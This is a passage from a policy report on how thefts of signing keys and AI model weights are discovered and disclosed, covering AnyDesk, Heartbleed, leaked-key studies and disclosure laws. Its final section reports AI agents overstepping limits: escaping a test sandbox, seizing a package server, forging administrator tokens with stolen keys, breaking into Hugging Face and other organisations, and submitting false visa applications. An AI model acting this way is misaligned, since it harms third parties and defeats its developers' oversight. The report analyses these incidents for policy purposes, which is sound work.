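BornCity's *AnyDesk hack confirmed as of December 2023; old certificate recalled* (2024) reports that the head of a company that used AnyDesk asked the CA, DigiCert, to revoke the certificate without waiting for AnyDesk to act. DigiCert began checking on 6 February and confirmed the revocation on 7 February, five days after AnyDesk's announcement. AnyDesk was apparently still working to its own timetable, since as late as 23 February it was telling customers that it would revoke its old certificates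 once all the new versions were out (AnyDesk, 2024).

AnyDesk also changed its description of when the intrusion began, from "late December" on 7 February to "December" two days later. The timing mattered because only programs signed before 19 December would remain valid, according to a later instalment of BornCity's *AnyDesk hack* (2024). That date would be too late if the intruder already had the key by then. BornCity suspected an earlier start but didn't prove one.

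No signed malware is known to have appeared before the revocation. AnyDesk said it had no sign that anyone was distributing tampered versions, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's response centre, knew of no exploitation in that country, according to its *TR-79* (2024). Unlike Microsoft's customers, AnyDesk's could protect themselves as soon as they heard. They could install the new version, and CIRCL pointed them to rules for detecting suspicious files signed with the old certificate. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act was not yet law, so AnyDesk had no specific duty to report a stolen software key, but it informed the authorities.

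The chip maker NVIDIA had less time in 2022. A gang called Lapsus$ attacked it on 23 February and soon published stolen files, including two signing certificates with their keys. By 5 March, ten days after the attack, outside researchers had found malware signed with these certificates, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. Here too, no American law specifically required NVIDIA to report the theft of the keys.

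Both NVIDIA certificates had expired, but they could still be used to sign malware. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applies looser rules to programs signed with certificates from before 29 July 2015, so that old hardware keeps working. Waiting for every replacement to be ready, as AnyDesk planned to, would have been reckless because anyone could download the NVIDIA keys. Researchers published searches to find the signed files, but users still depended on Windows or their antivirus software to block them.

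### What the owners controlled

The first public accounts from Microsoft, RSA and AnyDesk each left out something customers needed to judge their risk. Microsoft did not say that it was unsure how the thief got the key, RSA did not say what kind of data was stolen, and AnyDesk did not say whether the intruder had copied the key. Microsoft and RSA said more only after outside pressure, which came from the Board's questions in Microsoft's case and the attack on Lockheed Martin in RSA's. AnyDesk revised its dates while a blogger was disputing them, but its investigators might have reached the new dates anyway.

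The cases also suggest that it matters whether anyone besides the vendor can disable a compromised key. DigiCert could revoke AnyDesk's certificate when an outsider asked. On 15 June, the State Department knew more than Microsoft did but could not disable Microsoft's key.

These cases do not show how often vendors lose keys or how well they usually respond, because they include only incidents that were noticed and made public. The lack of known misuse at AnyDesk also does not show that its handling was safe, since the intruder may never have had the key or may have used it undetected.

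These cases can't show whether a legal disclosure deadline would have reduced the harm, because none of the companies faced one for the stolen key or seeds.

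## What studies of many incidents have measured

A single case can't show what would have happened under a different rule, so researchers have also studied many incidents together. Some followed thousands of key holders who learned of the same problem on the same day. Others wrote to the owners of leaked keys, or compared American states before and after they passed breach notification laws. No study randomly assigned reporting deadlines to companies, which would be the clearest way to measure the effect of a shorter deadline.

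### Weak Debian keys, six months later

On 13 May 2008 the makers of the Debian operating system announced that its copy of the encryption software OpenSSL had been producing predictable keys for nearly two years. A change intended to silence a testing tool's warnings had removed almost all the randomness. What was left depended mainly on the process ID, one of 32,768 numbers that the operating system gives to running programs. Three kinds of processor and three ways of handling one file also affected the result, so each key length had only

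32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912

possible keys. An attacker could compute them all in hours or days and then look up the private key for any public key on the list.

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, computed the same list and used it to test 59,100 web servers roughly once a day, starting four days after the announcement. They chose servers that people at the University of California, San Diego had recently visited, and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that were vulnerable at the start still had a weak key. The share was 49% when counted by certificate, partly because operators with one certificate on several machines tended to replace it sooner.

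Earlier research on ordinary software flaws had found that the number of affected machines halved every 10 to 20 days during an initial burst of repairs. The weak keys disappeared much more slowly, probably in part because many owners replaced them only when a certificate was due to expire. Yilek and colleagues suggest that waiting may have been rational. Most browsers didn't check for revocation, so a thief with the old key and certificate could keep impersonating the site even if its owner replaced the key and revoked the certificate.

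Certificate authorities (CAs) were part of the problem. In 34 cases, a site got a new certificate that also had a weak key. In 16 of those, the same CA had renewed the certificate with the same key, and in eight more, a different CA had certified the old key.

The survey missed the first four days, when the most careful owners may have acted. Records from the CA VeriSign suggested that few of its customers had replaced weak keys by then, but nobody checked this for the other CAs. The sample is also biased towards sites of interest to people at an American university.

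Some of the keys remained in use long after the survey. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that a 2013 scan found weak Debian keys on 31,111 servers that accept remote logins through SSH, or 0.34% of those with the same type of key. SSH keys normally have no expiry date, so nothing forced their owners to replace them.

### Heartbleed: most owners installed the fix and kept the key

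The next large test came on 7 April 2014, when the OpenSSL project announced a flaw called Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory in reply. That memory sometimes included the server's private key. OpenSSL didn't log these messages, so the server's owner couldn't tell whether anyone had taken the key. The safe response was to install the corrected software, get a certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

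Two teams measured how many owners of the million most popular websites did this. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, used roughly weekly scans of the internet to follow certificates on servers that had probably been vulnerable. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, followed sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement.

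| | Zhang and colleagues | Durumeric and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group followed | 107,712 certificates on servers that had been vulnerable | Sites still vulnerable after two days |
| Time after the announcement | About three weeks | About a month |
| Replaced the certificate | 27% | 10% |
| Revoked the old certificate | Under 13% | About 2% |
| Replacements that reused the exposed key | 4% | 14% |

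The two sets of results differ mainly because the teams followed different owners. The most diligent owners had already acted by the time Durumeric's team began, so the team was watching the slower ones. Both sets are correct, but the 10% figure alone would make website owners in general look worse than they were.

In Durumeric and colleagues' study of Heartbleed, owners patched 73% of the vulnerable machines in the sample within a month. Most owners did not also replace their keys, so any key stolen before the patch still worked.

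Replacing a certificate doesn't protect anyone if the new certificate uses the same exposed key. This can happen when an administrator sends the CA the old signing request again. CAs could have caught the mistake, but Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* describes a case in which a CA listed a certificate as revoked for key compromise and then issued a new one for the same key.

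Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of the CAs' revocation lists were less than a day old, so slow publication by CAs doesn't explain the low revocation rate. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that the delay came from people, either at the websites or at the CAs. Even among owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, 60% didn't have the old one revoked. About a fifth of those old certificates would have stayed valid for two years or more.

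Revocation was also expensive. When Cloudflare had its customers' certificates revoked, one CA's revocation list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that distributing a list that size would cost about $400,000 a month. The CA StartCom issued free certificates but charged its customers to revoke them.

Durumeric's team also compared Heartbleed with the Debian flaw. Server owners patched Heartbleed faster than owners had replaced weak Debian keys, but they were slower to replace their certificates. This is probably because a weak Debian key was certainly compromised, while a key on a Heartbleed server only might have been. If so, a notice that a key "may" have been exposed will prompt fewer owners to replace it than a notice that it was, even when they should replace it in both cases.

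Publicity also helped attackers. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before the announcement. The first attempt came 21.5 hours after the announcement, and attempts from nearly 700 sources followed. The stored traffic covered only some periods, so they could have missed earlier attacks. Keeping the flaw secret wouldn't have been safe for long, since a second team had found it independently within two weeks of the first.

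These studies show that telling people about a compromise isn't enough to protect them. Nearly all the owners could have known on the first day, but most exposed keys were still in use weeks later. Of the five dates set out at the start, t3 came early and t4 came late or never. Because everyone heard at the same time, the studies can't show how much more harm a month's delay would have caused.

### A randomised test of earlier notice

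Durumeric's team ran an experiment on notifying the operators of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed. Three weeks after the bug was announced, they searched the internet for servers that were still vulnerable, leaving out devices that their owners probably couldn't fix. They looked up the contact address for each network and randomly split the contacts into two groups. The first group got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable servers and advice on repairing them. The second got the same email on 7 May.

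Just before the second group was emailed, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had fixed at least one server, compared with 26.8% in the second, a rate 47% higher in the first group. The second group then caught up, and within a couple of weeks about 57% of each group had started repairs.

The experiment shows that a private message can prompt repairs by people who haven't acted after weeks of heavy news coverage, and that sending the message nine days earlier led to earlier repairs. But it tested notice from an outsider to the owner, while most reporting laws require notice from the owner to an authority. The measure of success was also modest. A contact with 100 vulnerable servers counted as having responded after fixing one, and the experiment didn't test key replacement.

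### Leaked keys that outsiders found

Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, studied private keys that people had published by mistake. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, had collected 945,560 different keys since 2021 from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Docker Hub, where developers share packaged software. GitGuardian and Google then searched Google's copies of old Certificate Transparency logs for certificates that matched the leaked keys.

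Ferry and colleagues found a match for 42,690 keys, or 4.5%. Many of the others were for uses that the logs don't cover, such as remote logins, or came from tests and documentation. On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of the matched keys still had at least one valid certificate, and the researchers confirmed that websites were using 921 of them. They found only 80 revoked certificates, and key compromise was the stated reason for three. For about a fifth of the valid keys from GitHub, the newest certificate was set to expire at least two years after the leak.

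The researchers then tried to warn the owners, but only 430 of the nearly 5,000 valid certificates named an organisation. The team sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 recipients, including 19 governments and a security company that runs a CA. By October 2025 they had received 54 replies. They describe this as a 9% response, which fits the 600 companies they had identified by name, but it is about 3% of all recipients. Even among companies identified with near certainty, only 36% replied. Two of 20 national computer emergency response teams had answered after a week.

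Nine companies accepted reports only through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Three handled the report properly, three asked for proof that the leak mattered, and three closed the report without doing anything.

The researchers had more success with CAs. None would pass on its customers' contact details, but most offered to revoke the certificates. The team sent 2,193 certificates to nine CAs. Each CA wanted proof in its own format, and it wasn't always clear which CA to ask.

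In January 2026 the team looked up the 2,622 keys in Firefox's revocation data:

| Status in January 2026 | Keys | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate had expired | 1,534 | 58% |
| Revoked | 484 | 18.5% |
| Not covered by Firefox's data | 506 | 19% |
| Still valid | 84 | 3% |
| CA not included in the data | 14 | 0.5% |

A separate check found that 78 of the 506 keys in the third row were also still valid, bringing the total to at least 162, or about 6%. The true number may be higher, because the table wouldn't show whether an owner had gotten a new certificate for a leaked key.

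For every key whose certificate had been revoked, there were three whose certificates had expired. Some of the expired certificates might have been revoked if they had lasted longer, but the comparison still supports the move to shorter lifetimes, provided owners change the key at each renewal. The paper counts revocations but doesn't time them, so it can't show whether the CAs met their 24-hour limit.

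This study is good evidence that outsiders can find exposed keys in large numbers and that many owners either don't know about the exposure or don't act on it. It can't show how often outsiders find a key before its owner does, because most owners who noticed a leak and promptly replaced the key would have dropped out of the sample by September 2025. The study also covers keys that people published by accident, which are far easier to find than keys that a thief keeps secret.

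Ferry and colleagues propose a public log of compromised keys that every CA would check before issuing a certificate. This would stop an owner from getting a certificate for a leaked key from another CA, as happened with the Debian keys. They also suggest adding a security contact to each certificate so that researchers don't have to guess email addresses.

### Who reports the failures of certificate authorities

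In 2019 Nicolas Serrano, Hilda Hadan and Jean Camp of Indiana University classified 379 certificate authority (CA) incidents from a collection of more than 1,300. For each one they recorded the cause and whether the CA itself had disclosed the incident. Software bugs caused about a quarter of the incidents, and misunderstanding of the rules caused nearly a fifth.

This record is unusually open, but readers can easily mistake who reported an incident for who discovered it. A CA often files its own report after an outsider has complained, as Let's Encrypt did in 2020. To measure discovery, a researcher has to find the first event in each report's timeline and trust the CA's account of it.

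The mix of recorded incidents also depends on what outsiders can see. Anyone can download a certificate from the public logs and check it for errors with a program, so outsiders find many badly formed certificates. They can't see a break-in at the CA or a copied key that nobody has used. If outsiders found, say, half of all recorded incidents, we would still know little about their chances of noticing a theft.

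### How long malware keeps a trusted signature

For stolen software keys, the important delay is the time between first misuse and revocation. According to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras searched for misuse in more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 data set for *Certified Malware* (2017). They identified 325 signed samples to study. Of these, 189 had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. The other 136 had malformed signatures, which an attacker can copy from a legitimate program without a key.

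*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) examined why revocation wasn't stopping signed malware. According to its slides, CAs had not revoked two thirds of the compromised certificates in the 2017 study. When CAs did revoke, they took more than five months on average after the signed malware first appeared.

That average includes both the time it took somebody to notice the malware and tell the CA and the time the CA then took to act. A CA that revoked within a day of being told could still have contributed a five-month delay to the average. The figure measures how long users were exposed, and it doesn't show that CAs broke any rule.

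Malware signed with a stolen key may stay trusted after the CA revokes the certificate, because programs timestamped before the revocation date remain valid. Kim and colleagues found that CAs sometimes set this date wrongly, which left signed malware trusted. A CA that bases the date on the earliest known malware sample will tend to set it too late, because the thief may have signed other samples earlier. They also found that some revocations never reached users' computers.

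Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) had already described timestamped malware whose signatures remained valid after the certificate was revoked. They proposed "hard" revocation, which would invalidate everything signed with the certificate, regardless of date. This would remove the need to guess when the theft happened, but legitimate programs would stop being trusted too. Hard revocation suits a certificate that a criminal obtained under a false name better than one stolen from a software company with millions of users.

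The samples are small and old, and they contain only malware that security companies had collected. A program that a spy agency signed for use against one victim would probably not be in them.

### What disclosure laws changed

The best-known study of a disclosure law concerns personal data. American states began at different times to require companies to tell people when their data had been breached, starting with California in 2003. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without such laws, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

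This design can separate the effect of a law from the general rise in identity theft, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't. But the data are complaints, and a law that tells more people about breaches may also lead more of them to complain, which would hide some of its benefit. National companies also often notified customers everywhere once a few states required it, which made the states without laws a weaker comparison group. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

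The result is also a poor guide to deadlines for stolen keys. Most of the state laws required notice without unreasonable delay but set no number of days, so the study compares having a duty to notify with having none. Someone who learns that a thief has their bank details can watch their account or freeze their credit, whereas an ordinary browser user who hears about a stolen intermediate key can do very little until the browser's maker blocks it.

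Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared the share prices of companies that disclosed cyberattacks with those of companies that withheld attacks that outsiders later revealed. Withheld attacks were associated with a fall of about 3.6% in the month of discovery, and disclosed attacks with a fall of about 0.7%.

The authors think the fivefold difference arises because managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks, which would have hurt the share price more even if disclosed. Some of the difference may be a penalty for concealment, but it isn't possible to tell how much from these figures. A fall in the share price also measures investors' losses, not harm to the people whose data or email a thief read.

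The SEC's four-day rule of 2023 gave smaller listed companies about six months longer to comply, so researchers could compare them with larger ones during that period. The comparison is weak because serious attacks are rare enough that six months gives few cases, and because large and small companies differ in many other ways. Counting filings is misleading too. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report incidents they had not judged material under a section of the form other than Item 1.05, so a later drop in Item 1.05 filings could mean only that companies had switched sections.

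### Incidents missing from the data

Amir, Levi and Livne could study hidden attacks only if somebody exposed them. If companies concealed 80 minor thefts and 20 serious ones, and outsiders exposed 5% of the minor ones and half of the serious ones, researchers would see four minor thefts and ten serious ones. Serious thefts would make up 71% of the concealed thefts they could study but only 20% of all concealed thefts.

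In this example, concealment looks more dangerous than it usually is. The bias could also make concealment look less dangerous than it is. A careful intruder who uses a stolen key sparingly may do great damage and never be caught, so the worst thefts would be missing from the data.

The Debian and Heartbleed studies largely avoid this problem because the researchers tested every server on their lists, whether or not anyone had reported it. This makes their figures the most reliable available. The researchers could test this way only because both flaws were detectable from outside, whereas no scan can reveal that a thief has a copy of a sound key.

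Thefts that companies discover and successfully hide never enter any data set, so the recorded share of thefts found by outsiders is too high. But outsiders don't always report what they find either. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) gives a first-person account of finding the flaw nearly a year before the announcement and not reporting it. The official date of discovery may therefore be well after somebody first knew.

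There is less evidence on delay. The Heartbleed emails show that notifying owners earlier can lead to earlier repairs, and the state laws suggest that requiring notification does some good. Neither compares one deadline with another, and researchers have found no substitute for that comparison. Europe could provide a comparison because several countries were late in writing NIS2 into national law, so similar companies became subject to the 24-hour warning requirement at different times. Researchers would need the dates of each theft, its discovery and its report, but the authorities keep most of those confidential.

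## How AI developers' incidents came to light

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of the weights of a leading closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. The publicly known incidents are two leaks of less closely guarded models, a theft from a hosting company, several break-ins in which intruders took other things, and a series of attacks in 2026 by the developers' own AI systems.

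### Leaks that announced themselves

Meta released its LLaMA family of language models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted a download link on the public forum 4chan, where anyone could see it, so nobody had to detect the leak. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it continued to approve researchers. It also sent copyright notices asking websites to remove copies, but these did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

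The French developer Mistral confirmed the next leak three days after it appeared online. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hobbyists noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its own servers. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral recognise it. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

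Neither leak would be reportable under today's AI laws, even if somebody had used the weights to injure people. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its weights) and each token of training text. For the largest LLaMA model, that gives

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

This is about an eighteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Miqu was about the same size and almost certainly falls below both too.

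### Weights taken from a hosting company

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of model weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered one on 6 October. In the other, on 24 October, intruders got in through a cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines, and took datasets and other AI-related data.

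Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks' statement of 9 November listed model weights among the data compromised in the later intrusion. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, also mentions partly built models, but places them in the earlier intrusion. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the stolen weights were probably versions that customers had adapted. None of these reports names a leading closed model.

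Fireworks noticed the later intrusion on the day it happened, according to Inc. Russia, but its customer Notion, which makes workplace software, heard about it nine days later. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that on 2 November the data seemed to be only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and on 8 November Notion had a final list. Notion began telling its own customers the next day. The first, reassuring description of the data turned out to be wrong, as did eMudhra's statement about its RSA keys.

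The reporting duty in the state AI laws applies to frontier developers, not to hosting companies that have never trained a frontier model. A frontier developer that kept its weights with such a company might depend on the host to tell it about a theft, and its own reporting deadlines would not start until the host did so.

### Incidents that the press reported

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months later. According to the newspaper, executives saw no need for an announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also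 believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

No AI law required a report in 2023, and current AI laws would not require one either, because the intruder took ideas but did not take the model weights. India's six-hour reporting rule was already in force and arguably applied, since it covers unauthorised access to data and ChatGPT had users in India. However, a report to CERT-In would not have made the incident public.

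In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that people had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had made the model available only to selected organisations. As far as is known, these people did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. California's clause does not cover unauthorised use alone, because it requires both unauthorised access to weights and an injury.

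Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also copy a model's abilities without its weights. OpenAI accuses people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of doing this in July 2026. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI said Moonshot had not broken into its systems. Distillation makes the theft of weights harder to prove, because a rival's model can closely resemble the original even if nobody stole them.

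Another case involved an insider. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced charges against a man who had been an OpenAI engineer at the time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. The reported charge concerns the device, not model weights, but an engineer who is allowed to open sensitive files is much harder to catch with automatic alarms than an outsider.

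### Hugging Face finds OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Some agents couldn't solve their tasks, so they broke out through a server that supplied software packages and went looking for the answers.

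The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test that is misusing the package server; they decide not to stop it |
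| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken over the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
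| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out three days after the intrusion ended. By then the company had reported the incident to the police, but it didn't yet know which model was behind the attack and hadn't finished checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It moved quickly partly because it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it would normally expect to take days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines. A company without one ready could lose days as its reporting deadlines approached.

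OpenAI linked the agents to the attack when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, OpenAI would probably still have found the credentials, but it would have had less reason to suspect such a large attack.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement gave no date, so readers could easily have thought OpenAI noticed the attack before Hugging Face announced it. The August report gave the order of events. OpenAI also admitted that a team had seen warning signs in late May, and that those leading the July response had not understood their significance. It calculated that a monitoring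 system it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

It is hard to say when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. Its staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the package server, but OpenAI couldn't have known about the attack on Hugging Face before 11 July, and the earliest reasonable date for discovery of the attack is probably 20 July. Under a rule requiring developers to report such an escape within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. The report would have helped only if the authority had persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI's own responders had looked at the same facts and let the tests continue, so an official with less information might easily have agreed.

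### Two stolen signing keys

The agents also stole signing keys. On 13 July they obtained the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrators' login tokens, and forged a token with it. OpenAI's alert came six days later, on the same day that agents in a separate test found the key material in files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent used the site's own signing material to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account.

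Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI mentioned a signing key in its first announcement. Hugging Face referred to "several credentials" and advised users to replace their access tokens, which was useful even without mention of the key. OpenAI's key gave access to an internal server that OpenAI could rebuild, so outsiders had nothing to revoke or replace. The 24-hour rule for website certificates didn't apply, because neither company was using its key for a website certificate.

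### Was a report due in California?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody had died or been injured and no catastrophe had occurred. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. If the law had required a report, OpenAI would have had to send it to the state within 15 days, but not to the public.

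KQED is right about the harm, but the exclusion is narrower than its account suggests. The exclusion is part of the category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls, and it applies only to tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking of a target program, not deception of OpenAI. The agents arguably did deceive OpenAI when they forged administrator credentials to get past its own controls.

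OpenAI could still argue that the behaviour didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That would be harder to argue after August, when OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. A report was therefore at least arguably due, by 4 August if counted from 20 July. OpenAI had told the public two weeks before that, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with the police and other authorities, so a duty to report would have changed little.

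*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. The SEC's four-day rule applies to listed companies, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed. If the agents had taken personal information, state data breach laws could have required notice to the people affected.

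### Was a report due in the EU?

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during security tests. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* quotes Commission officials, via Reuters, confirming that both developers had come forward. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against either developer because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

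Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had to report even this one.

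The argument depends on whether the incident caused a harm listed in the Act. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, and the agents copied private data. These effects could amount to serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but neither is obvious.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is much clearer. Its five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applied because the models carried out the breach themselves. Counting from 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. OpenAI met that deadline if its private briefing counted as an initial report.

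Bastians and Herbosch have good reason to doubt that the Act will cover later cases. An agent that enters a system and only looks around may cause none of the listed harms. Coverage also depends on the model involved, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. A company whose unreleased model acted alone could argue that the duty didn't apply.

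In one disputed case, OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

The Commission's published template for reporting serious incidents says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies less reluctant to report when they are unsure, though it doesn't settle what they must report.

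The AI Office can ask developers for information without waiting for them to report an incident. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests, some about security and model monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Office could use the same power to ask every large developer whether anyone has copied its weights, but so far as is known, it has asked about incidents that the companies had already disclosed.

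### Slower notices

The Hugging Face attack became public within days because the victim noticed it. Other victims of developers' agents seem to have waited much longer for disclosure. OpenAI reportedly learned in August that its agents had broken into an Australian government portal in June, and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out and at least 72 days after the break-in. Anthropic reportedly disclosed in October that its agents had submitted false visa applications in May and August.

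California's law probably didn't require a report of either incident, because neither is known to have injured anyone and deceiving a visa office is not the same as deceiving the model's developer. In the EU, a company could argue that neither incident caused any of the listed harms. The Code's five-day limit might cover the Australian break-in if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is unlikely to cover the visa applications, which involved no break-in as far as is known.

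Another gap in these laws is that they require a developer to notify an authority in the relevant state or the EU, but not the organisation its agents attacked. No AI law required OpenAI to inform Hugging Face, but it did so on the day it linked the attack to its agents.

| Incident | Who made it known | Report due under the AI laws of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Anonymous forum user | No, the model is too small |
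| Miqu, 2024 | Anonymous uploader, then Mistral | No, the model is almost certainly too small |
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | The New York Times | No, the intruder took no weights |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Bloomberg | Probably not |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Fireworks | Probably not, as a hosting company |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | California: arguable. EU: disputed under the Act, yes under the Code |
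| Australian portal, 2026 | OpenAI, to the government | California: probably not. EU: possibly under the Code |
| False visa applications, 2026 | Anthropic | Probably not |

### What this suggests about stolen weights

The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because the people who leaked the weights wanted others to have them. A spy or a rival company would want to keep them to itself. So we can't infer from these two leaks how often thieves take weights, and the lack of any confirmed theft from a leading developer is weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach private for more than a year, and nothing in American AI law would stop a developer from doing the same with stolen weights today if nobody was injured.

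The agents' attacks are also an imperfect guide to how a theft of model weights would be discovered. Agents that break into other companies leave traces on those companies' systems, where someone other than the developer can find them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days. A theft of weights may not leave traces on another company's systems, so discovering it depends much more on the developer's own alarms.

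In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had several warnings and its staff traced one to the right test, but they let the test continue. A developer's staff could likewise misjudge an alert about a large transfer of weights by mistaking the transfer for ordinary research. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached passwords and keys stored in the cloud. OpenAI said in its August summary that the events didn't affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but that assurance doesn't cover weights.

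All the agent incidents here come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. KQED points out that they are the only leading developers to have disclosed failures to contain their models, and that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have had failures they haven't disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced formal questions from the EU, and OpenAI has also faced a lawsuit. Their experience may discourage a developer from disclosing a theft of its weights that no one else has noticed.

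## What a notice of stolen weights can achieve, and who should receive it

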